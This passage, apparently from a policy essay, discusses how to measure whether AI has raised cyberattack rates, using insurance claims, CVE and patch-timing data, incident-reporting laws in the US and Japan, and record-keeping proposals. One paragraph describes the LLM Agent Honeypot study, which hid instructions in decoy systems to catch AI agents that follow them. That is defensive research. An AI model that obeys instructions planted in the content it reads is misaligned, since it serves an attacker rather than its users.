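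Unlike the other sources, insurers know how many customers could have made a claim, so they can calculate a claim rate. Coalition's fell 7% in 2024. An insurer with 100,000 policies and a rate of 1.48% would receive about 1,480 claims a year, and chance alone would move that number by up to about 5% either way. A single attack on a shared supplier would move it much further. Insured firms also differ from others because insurers often require precautions such as a second login step, and insurers don't see losses below the deductible. Still, if insurers published monthly claim rates by cause, with their customers' security measures held fixed, this would probably be the best existing series for detecting an effect of AI on successful attacks.

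The number of software flaws added to the CVE list each year rose from about 20,000 in 2021 to about 48,000 in 2025. This count depends as much on how hard people look for flaws as on how many exist. If defenders used AI to find and fix twice as many flaws, the count would double even though everyone would be safer.

Mandiant's series is the clearest case of a pre-trend. It measures the average time between the release of a patch and the first known attack on the flaw it fixes. The average was 63 days in 2018–19, 44 days in 2020 and early 2021, 32 days in 2021–22 and 5 days in 2023. It had already fallen by about half before chat assistants were in wide use, but someone who started the series in 2022 might credit AI with the whole fall from 32 days to 5.

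Mandiant's average time from patch to first attack also cannot fall below zero, because it excludes flaws that attackers exploited before a patch existed. In 2023, those made up 97 of the 138 flaws Mandiant studied. As attackers get faster, more flaws will be excluded, and the average for the rest could stop falling while the problem gets worse. Publishing the date of every patch and every first attack would avoid this.

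### Laws that change the share reported

The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which the US Congress passed in March 2022, requires organizations in sectors such as energy, health and finance to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. The requirement takes effect only when the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) completes a rule. CISA proposed one in April 2024 and estimated that it would cover about 316,000 organizations. It missed the October 2025 deadline for the final version and moved its target to May 2026. Reports would have covered some months before ChatGPT's release if they had started when the law passed, but even on the revised schedule they would begin more than three years after it.

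The United States also has no agency that measures cyberattacks the way the Bureau of Labor Statistics measures jobs. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress set up to review cyber policy, proposed a Bureau of Cyber Statistics in March 2020. A 2021 Senate bill to create one did not become law. Such a bureau could have set definitions, paid for a random survey and obtained anonymous claims data from insurers while AI agents were still rare.

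Japan is moving to a single window for reporting cyberattacks. Victims have had to report the same attack to the privacy regulator, the ministry in charge of their industry and the police, according to *サイバー攻撃事案報告制度の最前線* (出沼, 2025), a law firm newsletter article on the change. Simpler reporting should raise the share of attacks reported, while fewer duplicate reports should lower the count. In November 2026 the government also asked 258 infrastructure operators in 15 sectors to register their equipment and report incidents, according to ScanNetSecurity.

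These reforms will break the data series, but officials can limit the disruption by running the old count alongside the new one for a year. They should also record the dates of both the attack and the report, and give every incident a number that clients can quote when the attack came through a supplier. With these numbers, the commission could have quickly worked out how many of its 830 reports stemmed from the IDCF Cloud incident.

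AI developers must also report some incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to report within 72 hours. The California law covers severe events, such as a model escaping its developer's control and injuring someone, so developers would not normally have to report a thief who uses a chatbot to break into an online shop.

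Records under these laws start after a billion people were already using AI, so they include no data from before AI was widely used. The number of reports will also be small at first. If California received three reports in 2026 and nine in 2027, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven even if the underlying rate had stayed the same. Some of the increase might also come from companies learning what the law requires. The reports can still become a baseline for later systems if the states keep their definitions fixed and publish how many companies the laws covered each year.

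### What to record now

Attempts are the easiest factor to measure directly. Security researchers set up decoy systems, called honeypots, that look like real computers. Because these systems have no legitimate users, nearly every attempt to log in comes from an attacker or a scanner. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov of Palisade Research added a test for AI. They hid instructions in the decoy's text that an AI agent might follow but an ordinary script would ignore. They also timed the replies to distinguish AI agents from humans, who would answer more slowly. In three months they recorded about 8.1 million attempts and eight probable AI agents.

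Decoy results from before agents spread are a useful baseline if somebody keeps running the same decoys in the same way. Newer agents may be better at ignoring the hidden instructions in the decoys, so researchers would have to test the decoys regularly against current models to learn what share of agents they catch. Decoys also mostly attract attackers who try every target, so they reveal little about attackers who choose one company and study it for weeks.

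Counting attempts consistently makes the other factors easier to estimate. Suppose decoys in Japan had recorded three times as many attempts in October as in spring. Reports rose ninefold, so the remaining factor of three would have to come from a higher success rate, better detection, more willingness to report, or several reports of the same attack.

The success rate depends heavily on how fast defenders fix known flaws. Verizon's 2025 edition found that organizations took a median of 32 days to patch flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully fixed only 54% of these flaws. If attackers need 5 days to exploit a flaw, a typical organization is exposed for 27 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to 1 day and the defenders' to 10, the exposure falls to 9 days. Measuring only the attackers' speed would make it look as if exposure had grown.

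Investigators should also record how much skill an attack took. One rough measure is the time an intruder needs to get from the first compromised computer to others on the network. The security company CrowdStrike put the average for criminal groups at 98 minutes in 2021, 84 in 2022, 62 in 2023 and 48 in 2024. This time, too, was falling before AI could have had much influence. A better record would separate the sophistication of the attack from the skill of the attacker. An intruder who exploits a previously unknown flaw and then leaves the stolen files on an open server may be a beginner with a very capable tool. A rise in such cases would be a more specific sign of AI than faster attacks in general.

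Incident forms need a standard field for AI use, and a yes-or-no box would mostly collect guesses. The field could instead record the strength of the evidence:

- nobody looked for signs of AI
- investigators looked and found none
- the speed or pattern of the attack suggests AI
- investigators found traces, such as AI instructions left on a server
- an AI company confirmed it from its logs

With such a field, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office could have reported how many October attacks fell into each group. Two investigators should separately grade the same sample of cases to measure how often they agree.

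They should also grade some cases from 2021 and 2022 to find out how often an attack from before chat assistants looks like the work of AI. This part is urgent because the investigators need the victims' system logs, which many companies delete within a year.
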